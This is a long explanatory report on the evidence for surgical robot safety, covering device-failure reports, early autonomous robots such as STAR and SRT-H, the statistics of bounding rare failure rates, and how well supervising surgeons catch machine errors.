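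Device failures and surgeons' mistakes need different remedies, so it matters which one harmed a patient. Of the 410 injury reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues read, 254 involved a malfunction and 29 involved a mistake by the surgeon or staff. These counts don't show that malfunctions injure nine times as many people as mistakes do, because the reports come from MAUDE, a database about devices. Manufacturers and distributors sent 98 per cent of the reports, and a surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel with a working robot has little reason to file one.

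The term "malfunction" also covers faults outside the robot itself. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, notes that most faults in gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020 were in accessories. A worn tip cover, for example, counts as a device failure, even though somebody should have inspected it before the operation.

Trials don't separate the surgeon's effect from the robot's either, because they measure what happens to patients, and each patient is treated by both together. The learning analysis in ROLARR probably comes closest, since results varied with the surgeon's experience while the technology stayed much the same. Some of the surgeons' mistakes also come from the robot's design. If surgeons in many hospitals press the same wrong pedal, and not just one surgeon who needs practice, the manufacturer should move it.

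The two causes often combine. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a chest operation in which an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error. The team had not been adequately trained for such a fault and could not clear the error. The surgeon decided to carry on and work the camera by hand instead of converting to another method. The operation became very long, the gas that held the chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. Replacing the component would have repaired the robot, but the team would still have needed training for such failures.

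## What has been shown about robots that operate by themselves, and how much testing would be enough?

There is far less evidence about robots that decide from camera images how to move inside the body than there is about the da Vinci. In the laboratory, they have stitched a pig's bowel, clipped and cut the tubes of a pig's gallbladder, and removed a rabbit's appendix. The best-documented experiments used between four and eight animals or organs each, and no human patient seems to have had such an operation yet. The experiments show that these tasks are possible, but it would take a thousand operations or more to show that serious failures are rare. Some of that testing could be done without putting patients at risk.

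### Stitching bowel in live pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), built at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, sewed two ends of a live pig's bowel together in keyhole surgery under human supervision. Uneven stitches can make this join, called an anastomosis, leak into the abdomen. The team reported the operation in January 2022, after about ten years of development, according to *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*, an article from the American engineering society ASME. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that the experiment used four pigs and that STAR spaced and sized its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did.

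STAR needed a lot of preparation. The team put markers on the bowel that show up in near-infrared light, and a special endoscope (the camera that goes into the body) located them and measured the surface in three dimensions. Software then planned the stitches, and hand-written rules set the order of actions. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told The Robot Report, a trade publication, that it was like teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

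Some of the consistent stitches also took more than one attempt. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, another review, reports that in live animals STAR placed 66.28 per cent of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, so about one in three needed correcting. A surgical robot's failure rate means little until somebody has defined which failures count, because a missed stitch matters little if the robot tries again, but a mistake in cutting would matter a great deal.

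### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

Krieger's next robot, SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), learned by imitating people instead of following hand-written rules. It runs on a da Vinci with modified controls. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed its part of the operation on all eight.

A surgeon removing a gallbladder first frees it from the surrounding tissue, then clips and cuts the duct and the artery that lead to it, and finally takes it out. Krieger told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that SRT-H concentrated on the clipping and cutting. This stage is delicate because a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct can injure the patient for life.

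*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data and divides the stage into 17 tasks. One task is grasping the neck of the gallbladder, six are placing clips (three on each tube), and two are cutting the tubes. The other eight are moves back to the starting position, where somebody can load a new clip or change the tool.

The data contain more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, performed them at the robot's controls. They repeated each task many times on the same organ, using clips that didn't lock and scissors that they didn't fully close. They also recorded recoveries, in which they deliberately started with the instruments in a bad position and then corrected it.

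SRT-H has two neural networks, one that chooses what to do and one that works out the movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level network takes the five latest frames from the endoscope. It produces the next task in words, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a correction in words, such as an instruction to move the right arm to the right.
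2. If the flag is "no", the low-level network receives the task. If it is "yes", the low-level network receives the correction instead.
3. The low-level network combines that instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.
4. The robot carries out a portion of the movement, and the cycle starts again.

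Because the instructions are in words, a person can also step in and give one aloud. Videos on the team's own web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show corrections working. In one, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and a correction redirects it to a single tube. In another, it overshoots and comes back.

The high-level network predicted the next task correctly 97 per cent of the time and set the flag correctly 95 per cent of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 options only 70 per cent of the time. The robot still completed the procedure on every organ, probably because a poor correction lasts only until the network runs again three seconds later. In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved less and more smoothly but took nearly 41 per cent longer. The team altered the instruments for this comparison so that they did not clip or cut, which let the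 surgeon and the robot work on the same organs.

Kim and colleagues describe the robot as working "fully autonomously without human intervention". That is fair for the clipping and cutting movements, but people loaded the clips and swapped the tools. Before the training recordings, people had also freed the two tubes from the surrounding tissue so that both were clearly visible. In a real operation, much of the judgement goes into that dissection.

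Some press coverage was less careful about what the robot operated on. The robot worked on real organs, and there was no patient. The Robot Report's headline nevertheless mentioned a "realistic patient", and Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* described a model.

### Live animals since then

A robot from the Chinese University of Hong Kong has since done three smaller jobs in live animals: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. CUHK (2025) reports that the system learned in a simulator and then worked in the animals without further training, guided only by the endoscope picture. The university describes the robot's accuracy as consistent but doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so we can't estimate its reliability from the report.

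The most informative live-animal experiment is reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, South Korea, September 2026). The researchers fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained a control program, or policy, on the recordings. It then operated on four other rabbits with two general-purpose robot arms and a live electrosurgical instrument, which cuts with electric current.

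The robot completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. It controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds in each, from the approach to the final cut. A surgeon had placed the instruments beforehand, pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in, and could take over at any moment. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over one robotic arm in an awkward position, a safety limit stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

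Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth case to the arm's controller, not to the policy. That distinction helps an engineer repair the system, but a patient relies on both. When all four attempts are counted, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 19 to 99 per cent.

Surgeons remotely controlled the widely reported humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026, so the experiment is not evidence about robots that choose their own movements. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* reports two operations, and The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* adds that a human drove every movement. The headline of Curl (2026), *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, could easily give the opposite impression, although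 the line beneath it explains that surgeons were at the controls. The experiment shows that cheap, human-shaped machines can hold surgical instruments steadily enough for a surgeon to use them.

### What eight successes in a row can prove

A fairly unreliable robot could succeed in eight operations out of eight by chance. If a robot fails in a share *p* of operations, and each operation is independent of the others, the chance that it completes *n* operations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot that fails 8 per cent of the time therefore has about an even chance of completing eight in a row without a failure.

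Statisticians turn this into an upper bound by finding the highest *p* at which a clean run would still have at least a one in twenty chance of happening, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 31 per cent for *n* = 8. When *n* is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Clean operations or tasks in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
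|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 136 | 2.2% |
| 998 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound of 31 per cent is an upper limit on SRT-H's failure rate, not an estimate of it. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would, after seeing the results from the eight gallbladders, put the chance of failure in the next operation at one in ten. Someone who knows the engineering well might reasonably expect better, but that confidence would come from knowing the design, not from the eight results, which can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

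Counting tasks instead of organs reduces the upper bound on the failure rate. The robot completed 72 tasks that involved grasping, clipping or cutting, nine on each of eight organs, for a bound of 4.1 per cent. Counting all 17 tasks per organ gives 136 successes and a bound of 2.2 per cent, but one objection is that eight of the 17 are moves back to the starting position.

The more serious objection is that tasks on the same organ are not independent. If the two tubes lie close together in one animal, every clip on that organ is harder to place. The standard correction for this divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks per organ and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *r* = 0.1, the 136 tasks count as about 52 independent ones and the bound is roughly 6 per cent. With *r* = 0.5, they count as about 15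 and the bound is roughly 18 per cent. Nobody can estimate *r* from a run without failures, so the effective sample size is somewhere between 8 and 136.

*EndoRSI* (2026) tested robots that steer an endoscope through pigs' windpipes, with seven attempts per windpipe for each control method. It correctly counted only the windpipes as independent units and treated the repeated attempts as technical repetitions. The larger of its two rounds of testing included 147 attempts on three windpipes.

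The bound has to be far lower for serious injury. Suppose surgeons doing an operation by hand seriously injure 3 in 1,000 patients, and a hospital wants to know that a robot does no worse. The robot would need to complete 998 operations in a row without a serious injury to bring the bound down to that rate.

A robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, and one three times as safe, injuring 1 patient in 1,000, would have a 37 per cent chance. If the hospital allowed one injury, it would need about 1,600 operations to reach the same bound. A randomised trial comparing the robot directly with surgeons would have to be even larger. It would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the robot had doubled the injury rate from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. By comparison, the REAL trial of rectal cancer surgery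 randomised 1,240 patients in total.

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, argues that the early stitching experiments changed the clinical question from "whether" autonomy is safely useful to "where" it is. This is reasonable for precision and consistency, since four pigs and a few dozen stitches can reveal a large difference in how evenly a robot sews. It is still an open question whether autonomy is safe with respect to rare injuries.

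### How small failure rates add up over an operation

The chances of success multiply from step to step, as they do for a bone mill's planning, registration and cutting. If a robot succeeds at each of SRT-H's 17 tasks 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 17 only 84 per cent of the time (0.99^17 ≈ 0.843). To complete them all in 99.7 per cent of operations, it would have to succeed at each one 99.98 per cent of the time, or fail about once in 5,700 attempts. These tasks cover only one of the three parts of a gallbladder removal.

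*SRT-H* makes the same point about long procedures and proposes building robots that recover from small mistakes instead of trying to prevent every one. If a robot goes wrong in 1 per cent of tasks but recovers nine times out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of tasks end in failure. Over all 17 tasks, this reduces the failure rate of the whole operation from about 16 per cent to less than 2 per cent, even though the robot's first attempts are no more accurate.

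How far this helps depends on whether the mistake is reversible. The robot can repeat a missed grasp, and someone can usually remove a misplaced clip, but the robot cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct. Only two of SRT-H's 17 tasks are cuts, so the eight organs provide just 16 examples of the action that matters most for safety. Even if those cuts were independent, 16 without a failure would give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 17 per cent on the failure rate per cut.

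### What the bounds leave out

The formula assumes that future operations resemble the test operations, but SRT-H's operations on living patients clearly would not. In the set-up Hansen and colleagues describe, one robot arm held the organ still, a rack supported it from below, a clamp stopped bile from running out, and the camera stayed in one place. In a living patient, breathing moves the liver and gallbladder, cut vessels bleed, and blood and smoke can hide the tubes.

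Kim and colleagues changed the robot's starting position and coloured the tissue with red dye to imitate blood. The robot coped with both changes, although it had not trained on dyed tissue. This is useful evidence that a new colour alone doesn't make it fail. But the dye was already on the tissue, so the test didn't reproduce bleeding from a torn artery, where blood wells up again after the robot has looked.

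A removed organ also can't suffer most of the injuries that matter. A bile leak, for example, may not make a patient ill until days after the operation. Even a thousand perfect results on removed organs would therefore only put an upper limit on the rate of incomplete tasks, and the rate of injury to patients would remain unknown.

The evidence also leaves out unusual anatomy. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of the pig organs, for example because the artery crossed the duct or had extra branches. Krieger told The Robot Report that SRT-H is like a robot that can "navigate any road, in any condition", but SRT-H's training data leave out the most awkward anatomy. If one patient in ten had such anatomy and the robot failed in half of those cases, its overall failure rate would be at least 5 per cent, and tests on ordinary anatomy would not reveal this, however many succeeded.

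A hospital could sensibly exclude the same patients if it could identify them in advance, but the team may discover a crossed artery only during the dissection. The robot would then need to detect reliably that it should not continue, and someone would have to test that ability separately, on the unusual cases.

The rabbit experiment shows how a modest change in equipment can disable part of a system. Yee and colleagues intended the policy to recognise the phase of the operation from the endoscope picture, but with the endoscope they used for the live operations, it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. The team had seen the same component fail in a rehearsal on a dead rabbit, so they had arranged for the surgeon to indicate the phase by pressing a key. A hospital that replaced its cameras after approval might not run a rehearsal that would reveal such a failure.

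Changes to the software raise the same problem, as they did with TruDi. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs of their policy in a simulator and found that small changes had large effects. The deployed version made three movements before planning again. Reducing this to one raised the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point from 19 to 69 per cent.

They also found that a common measure of progress improved as the robot became less safe. Engineers often judge a policy by how closely its predicted movements match recorded human ones. As the team let training adjust more of the network that processes the images, this match steadily improved, by about 7 per cent in all, while dangerous runs rose from 1 in 16 (6 per cent) to 11 in 16 (69 per cent). Each version had only 16 simulated runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely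 to explain so large a rise. A manufacturer that released the later versions because they scored better would have made the robot less safe.

Correcting the text on a screen doesn't call for another thousand test operations. If even the smallest update cancelled all earlier evidence, nobody could ever improve a surgical robot. But when a manufacturer changes the part that controls movement, it should have to show why the old results still apply, and a better score on recorded data isn't enough to show that.

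### Can simulation and staged trials spare patients?

Few people would agree to be among the first thousand patients of a robot whose injury rate might be as high as 31 per cent. The usual reply, which is partly right, is that they don't have to be, because engineers can do much of the testing in simulators, on removed organs and in animals, and then introduce the robot one task at a time.

Simulators are good at eliminating bad designs. Yee and colleagues ran 16 simulated operations for each of their 31 designs, about 500 in all, without using any animals. One type of image-processing network led to dangerous runs 88 per cent of the time and another 6 per cent, so even 16 runs were enough to reject the first. The Hong Kong robot's success in live animals, after training only in simulation, shows that a simulator can capture much of what matters.

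Measuring rare failures is much harder, because a simulator contains only the hazards that people built into it. Researchers must also check it against real operations. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a simulator that learned from recordings to generate video of the results of a surgical robot's movements. Its researchers ran a version of SRT-H both in the simulator and on a real robot with pig tissue, and the success rates were almost identical. But the comparison covered only three tasks with three trials each. Even if the simulator and the real robot had agreed in all nine trials, they could still disagree up to 28 per cent of the time.

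The rabbit policy is an example of such disagreement. The chosen version had dangerous runs in 19 per cent of simulated operations, but none in 15 sessions on a dead rabbit or in the three live operations. Here the simulator seems to have overestimated the danger, which is safer than underestimating it, but the next simulator might do the opposite.

Removed organs are also a limited substitute for living tissue. Yee and colleagues trained their live-animal policy twice, once from scratch and once starting from a policy trained on dead rabbits. When they used all their live recordings, the earlier training made almost no difference, and they concluded that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. This finding is about training, not testing, but it suggests that good results on dead tissue are only a weak guide to how a robot will perform in a living body.

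Engineers could also test the software silently. During ordinary operations, it would receive the camera picture and propose movements that nobody carries out, and engineers would compare these with what the surgeon does. This would expose no patient to risk and could cover thousands of cases, including unusual ones. It would be a good way to check whether the software identifies the right duct. It would be a much weaker test of whether the movements are safe, because a robot's own small errors lead it into positions that the surgeon never reaches, and because close agreement with human movements went along with more danger in the rabbit study's simulations.

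Staged trials protect the earliest patients from a grossly unsafe robot. If a robot injured one patient in ten, a first stage of 20 patients would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing at least one injury, and the trial could stop. If it injured 6 in 1,000, twice the rate assumed for surgeons, the chance would be only 11 per cent. Staging therefore reduces the harm an unsafe robot can do before somebody notices, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to detect a slightly unsafe one.

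That number of operations is easier to reach once a robot is in use. According to *SRT-H*, American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, or more than 1,900 a day, so the country performs a thousand of these operations in about half a day. If hospitals recorded every robotic case and its outcome from the start, instead of relying on voluntary reports, they could reach a useful bound within months. Patients treated in those months would still be taking part in a test and should be told so.

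Approving one task at a time has advantages. A robot that only places clips would place six in each gallbladder operation, so testing a thousand placements would take about 170 patients, though clips in the same patient are again not independent. The cause of a failure would be easier to find, and the surgeon would do everything else. But tasks approved separately can fail at the transition from one to the next. In the rabbit study, the one operation that the robot didn't complete went wrong when the surgeon handed over control.

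How much testing is enough also depends on what treatment the patient would otherwise get. In August 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded the manufacturer Philips up to $33.7 million to develop robotic treatment for acute stroke. *Philips Wins $33.7M ARPA-H Award to Scale Autonomous Robotic Thrombectomy* (Pennic, 2026) lists Johns Hopkins among the partners, and *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (IO+, 2026) describes the aim as remote, automated treatment. In a thrombectomy, a specialist threads a thin tube through the arteries to the brain and pulls out a clot, and brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment.

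For a patient hours away from a thrombectomy specialist, a robot that seriously injured 3 in 100 patients might be much better than no thrombectomy at all, and 99 operations without a serious injury would be enough to show that the rate was no higher than that. The same evidence would be inadequate in a city hospital with a specialist on duty. If regulators approved the robot for remote patients on this evidence, they would have to prohibit its use in hospitals where a specialist is available.

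A supervising surgeon can lower the requirement further if she notices the robot's dangerous errors and stops them in time. Suppose the target is again 3 injuries in 1,000 operations. If she stops nine dangerous errors out of ten, the robot can make a dangerous error in 3 per cent of operations and still meet the target, and about 100 operations without such an error would be enough to show that it does. If she stops only half, about 500 would be needed.

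## Can a supervising surgeon catch the machine's mistakes?

Supervising surgeons catch some of a machine's mistakes, but nobody has shown that they catch nearly all of them. Surgeons rejected about four in ten wrong AI suggestions in what seems to be the only experiment to measure this with pictures from robotic operations. The experiment used still pictures and a mock-up AI, so the figure is not the rate at which surgeons catch a real robot's mistakes. Decades of research on pilots and other supervisors suggests that people are poor at this job and may get worse at it as the machine improves.

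A surgeon supervising a robot that acts by itself can protect the patient from its mistakes only if she is paying attention, recognises the error, has time to stop it and can finish the operation herself. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones had, she would rescue the patient in about 66 per cent of cases (0.9^4 ≈ 0.656). Yet her supervision is the usual assurance given about such robots. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, an interview study from July 2026, every participant expected the surgeon to be in the room even if the robot did the operating.

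### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested whether surgeons recognise wrong suggestions in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. They used 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with mock AI overlays that marked where to cut. According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary by the surgical newsletter STITCHES, the 19 surgeons accepted 76.9 per cent of the right guides and 43 of the 71 wrong ones (60.6 per cent). They therefore caught 28 wrong guides, or 39.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this catch rate is about 29 to 51 per cent, but it should be wider because answers from the same surgeon are not independent.

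The surgeons did accept right guides more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Psychologists measure this ability with a score called d′ ("d-prime"). It is the distance between two bell curves, one for how convincing right guides look to the judge and one for how convincing wrong guides look, counted in standard deviations. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate into a position on the bell curve, written *z*, and subtracts:

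d′ = *z*(0.769) − *z*(0.606) ≈ 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

A score of 0 would mean that the surgeons could not tell right guides from wrong ones. With a score of 0.47, someone shown a right guide and a wrong one side by side would pick the right one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

The surgeons' decisions were correct 65.4 per cent of the time overall. That figure and the acceptance rates imply that 160 of the 231 guides were right, so a surgeon who accepted every guide without looking would have been correct 69 per cent of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the surgeons, because blind acceptance catches no errors and accepting a wrong cut is usually worse than rejecting a right one.

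A surgeon with a low d′ can't fix the problem by being stricter. To catch nine wrong guides in ten, she would have to reject about four in five of the right ones, and no one would use a system on those terms. If instead she grew more trusting and rejected only one right guide in 20, she would catch only about 12 per cent of the wrong ones. (Both figures assume that the two bell curves have the same width.)

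If 5 per cent of a system's guides were wrong and surgeons accepted guides at the rates in the experiment, about 3 per cent of all guides would be both wrong and accepted (0.05 × 0.606 ≈ 0.030). About 4 per cent of the accepted guides would be wrong, compared with 5 per cent before the surgeons checked. The surgeons would reject about 11 right guides for each wrong one they caught.

A catch rate this low would also make a robot much harder to approve. About 100 operations without a dangerous error were enough to show that a robot met the target of 3 injuries in 1,000 when the supervisor stopped 90 per cent of such errors, but about 600 would be needed if the supervisor stopped only 39 per cent.

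The experiment could have made the surgeons look worse than they are. In a real operation, a surgeon knows the patient and can move the camera, pull on the tissue and watch how it responds. She also has more reason to be careful, since a careless answer in the experiment would hurt nobody. And surgeons may have accepted some of the wrong guides because a cut is hard to judge from one still frame, with or without an AI. The acceptance rates alone don't show how much was due to that difficulty and how much to automation bias.

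Other features made the task easier than supervising a robot. Nothing was moving, so the surgeons did not have to stop an instrument. About three in ten guides were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product, so the surgeons had good reason to be suspicious.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine didn't warn them, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Suppose a surgical robot is designed to sound an alarm near the bile duct. The surgeon makes an error of omission if the alarm fails and she takes the silence to mean that the duct is far away. She makes an error of commission if she cuts where the overlay on her screen marks, even though she can see the duct there.

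The classic experiment on omission used a basic flight simulator. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick recruited 80 students and gave half of them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only the flight instruments. *Automation*, a report on the same kind of comparison, argues that the aid must have caused the difference, because both groups faced the same events and general carelessness would have affected both. The report also found that the aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it didn't fail. A hospital that looked only at average performance might conclude that such an aid had no drawbacks.

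Errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, are harder to prevent than they might seem. Some people don't check the advice, or check only part of it. Others see the contrary evidence but explain it away, or look at it without taking it in. Eye-tracking data showing that a surgeon looked at the right part of the screen is therefore only weak evidence that she checked the advice.

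People may follow a robot even after watching it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech showed this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For half of them it performed badly on the way, going into the wrong room and travelling in circles, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

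All 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it fail. By the same calculation that bounds a surgical robot's failure rate, at least 79 per cent of people like those 13 would probably do the same. In further tests, some volunteers followed the robot even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The volunteers may not have been as gullible as this suggests. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggest that people may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Most were students in a building they didn't know, whereas a surgeon knows the anatomy and has the authority to overrule the machine. The result also depended on the setting, since people in earlier computer tests without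 a realistic emergency stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette's team suspects that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. If so, surgeons would be most at risk of following a robot blindly during a sudden bleed, when they have the least time to check it.

Experienced doctors are less likely to follow wrong advice from AI, but they still sometimes do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in which junior radiologists followed wrong AI advice most often and experienced ones still followed it some of the time. Surgeons show a similar leniency towards written advice. In an experiment by Leon and colleagues, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. After seeing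 experts' answers, they withdrew their approval in 7.57 per cent of ratings and gave approval they had first withheld in 2.59 per cent, so by their own later judgement they had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Automation bias affects how people judge what they see, but a supervisor may also stop looking. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots, concludes from this and later work that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours.

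A good surgical robot would make supervision even duller. Suppose it makes a dangerous error in one operation out of 200, and a surgeon supervises 200 operations a year. She would have to catch about one error a year, and it might last a few seconds.

Supervisors also watch a machine less closely when they think it is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand. Watching less closely is partly sensible, since checking takes effort and a reliable machine needs less of it, but supervisors may cut back too far.

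A better robot could therefore, in principle, injure more patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes a dangerous error in 3 per cent of operations and the surgeon stops 90 per cent of these errors, so 3 patients in 1,000 are harmed. An improved version makes dangerous errors in only 1 per cent of operations, but if the surgeon relaxes and stops only half of them, 5 patients in 1,000 are harmed. The improvement helps patients only if she still stops more than 70 per cent of the errors. Nobody seems to have measured how surgeons' catch rates change as a surgical robot improves, so a rate measured with one version may not hold for the next.

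Making the robot slightly less reliable probably wouldn't keep the surgeon alert. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was.

### Taking over in time

A surgeon who notices that something is wrong still has to work out what is happening. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is going on around you, what it means and what will probably happen next. People keep this knowledge up to date when they do a task by hand, but often lose track when they watch a machine do it. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves the human operator with two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Someone who has only been monitoring may be badly prepared to take over.

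In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task in which a computer program offered advice or made the decisions. When the program failed, the people who had understood the situation least were slower to decide what to do. People lost less awareness of the situation when they kept more control, which suggests that much of the loss comes from passively receiving decisions.

Surgeons can lose track of their surroundings even when they control every movement the robot makes. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a review, notes that surgeons at a console tend to become immersed in the picture and can't clearly see the patient, the robot's arms or their colleagues. The arms often collide with the assistant at the bedside. Other members of the team can warn the surgeon, but they may disengage when the robot leaves them less to do. An autonomous robot could cause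 the surgeon to disengage for the same reason.

The surgeon may also have too little time to react. Suppose an instrument 5 millimetres from an artery mistakenly starts moving towards it at 10 millimetres a second. She has half a second to see the movement, judge it to be wrong and stop the robot. At 2 millimetres a second, she would have two and a half seconds. The catch rate therefore depends on how fast the robot moves near delicate tissue as well as on her alertness. A surgeon who approves a plan before anything moves, as in bone milling, has no such deadline, but she can't catch errors that arise later.

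*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the burden on a human supervisor who must decide when to intervene. She has to watch the robot continuously and predict what it will do next. The paper instead has the robot estimate its own uncertainty and request help when the estimate is high. This relieves the supervisor only for errors that the estimate flags. If the robot misidentifies a duct while its estimated uncertainty is low, it won't request help.

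Experience can make people intervene later. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novice, intermediate and experienced users as they supervised a moving robot that ran into problems such as getting stuck near a wall. The more experienced users waited significantly longer than the novices because they knew that the robot could sometimes recover without help. Waiting is often wise when a robot is merely stuck, and SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, did recover from many of its own errors. But a surgeon who had watched it recover many times might wait too long to intervene before a cut.

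Once the supervising surgeon decides to step in, the whole team has to act. Converting to open surgery in an emergency also means moving the robot out of the way, often while the patient bleeds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, a systematic review, reports that Zattoni and colleagues had a team rehearse this 20 times for prostate surgery. The time to conversion fell by 55.2 per cent, and slower conversions involved more errors, most often because people did things in the wrong order. The improvement shows how slow a team may be if it has never rehearsed.

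These rehearsals were for robots that a surgeon controls, and there seem to be no experiments on taking over from an autonomous surgical robot. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* used the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, but its 15 participants were drivers taking over a simulated car. In the rabbit experiment described earlier, a surgeon could take over at any moment, but four animals were too few to measure how often such takeovers succeed.

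### Do surgeons lose the skill to take over?

If a robot did most gallbladder removals, surgeons would get less practice at them. They would still have to take over in the hardest cases, after months or years of mostly watching. No study has followed surgeons through such a change, so the argument relies on evidence from other fields, mainly colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. AI systems now mark possible growths on the screen during the exam.

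Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the system was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, about one patient in 17 went home with an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

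That "if" is very uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign exposure to AI. They adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but the centres had also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that busier or more tired doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

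Two other results in the paper are reasons for caution. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent. Workload or a change in patients would explain a fall on days both with and without the AI, but so would doctors relaxing too much even when they had its help. Doctors also found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before (0.062 per examination) and after (0.063). Deskilling may have affected only the detection of less dangerous growths, or the study may have been too small to detect a change in the rarer ones.

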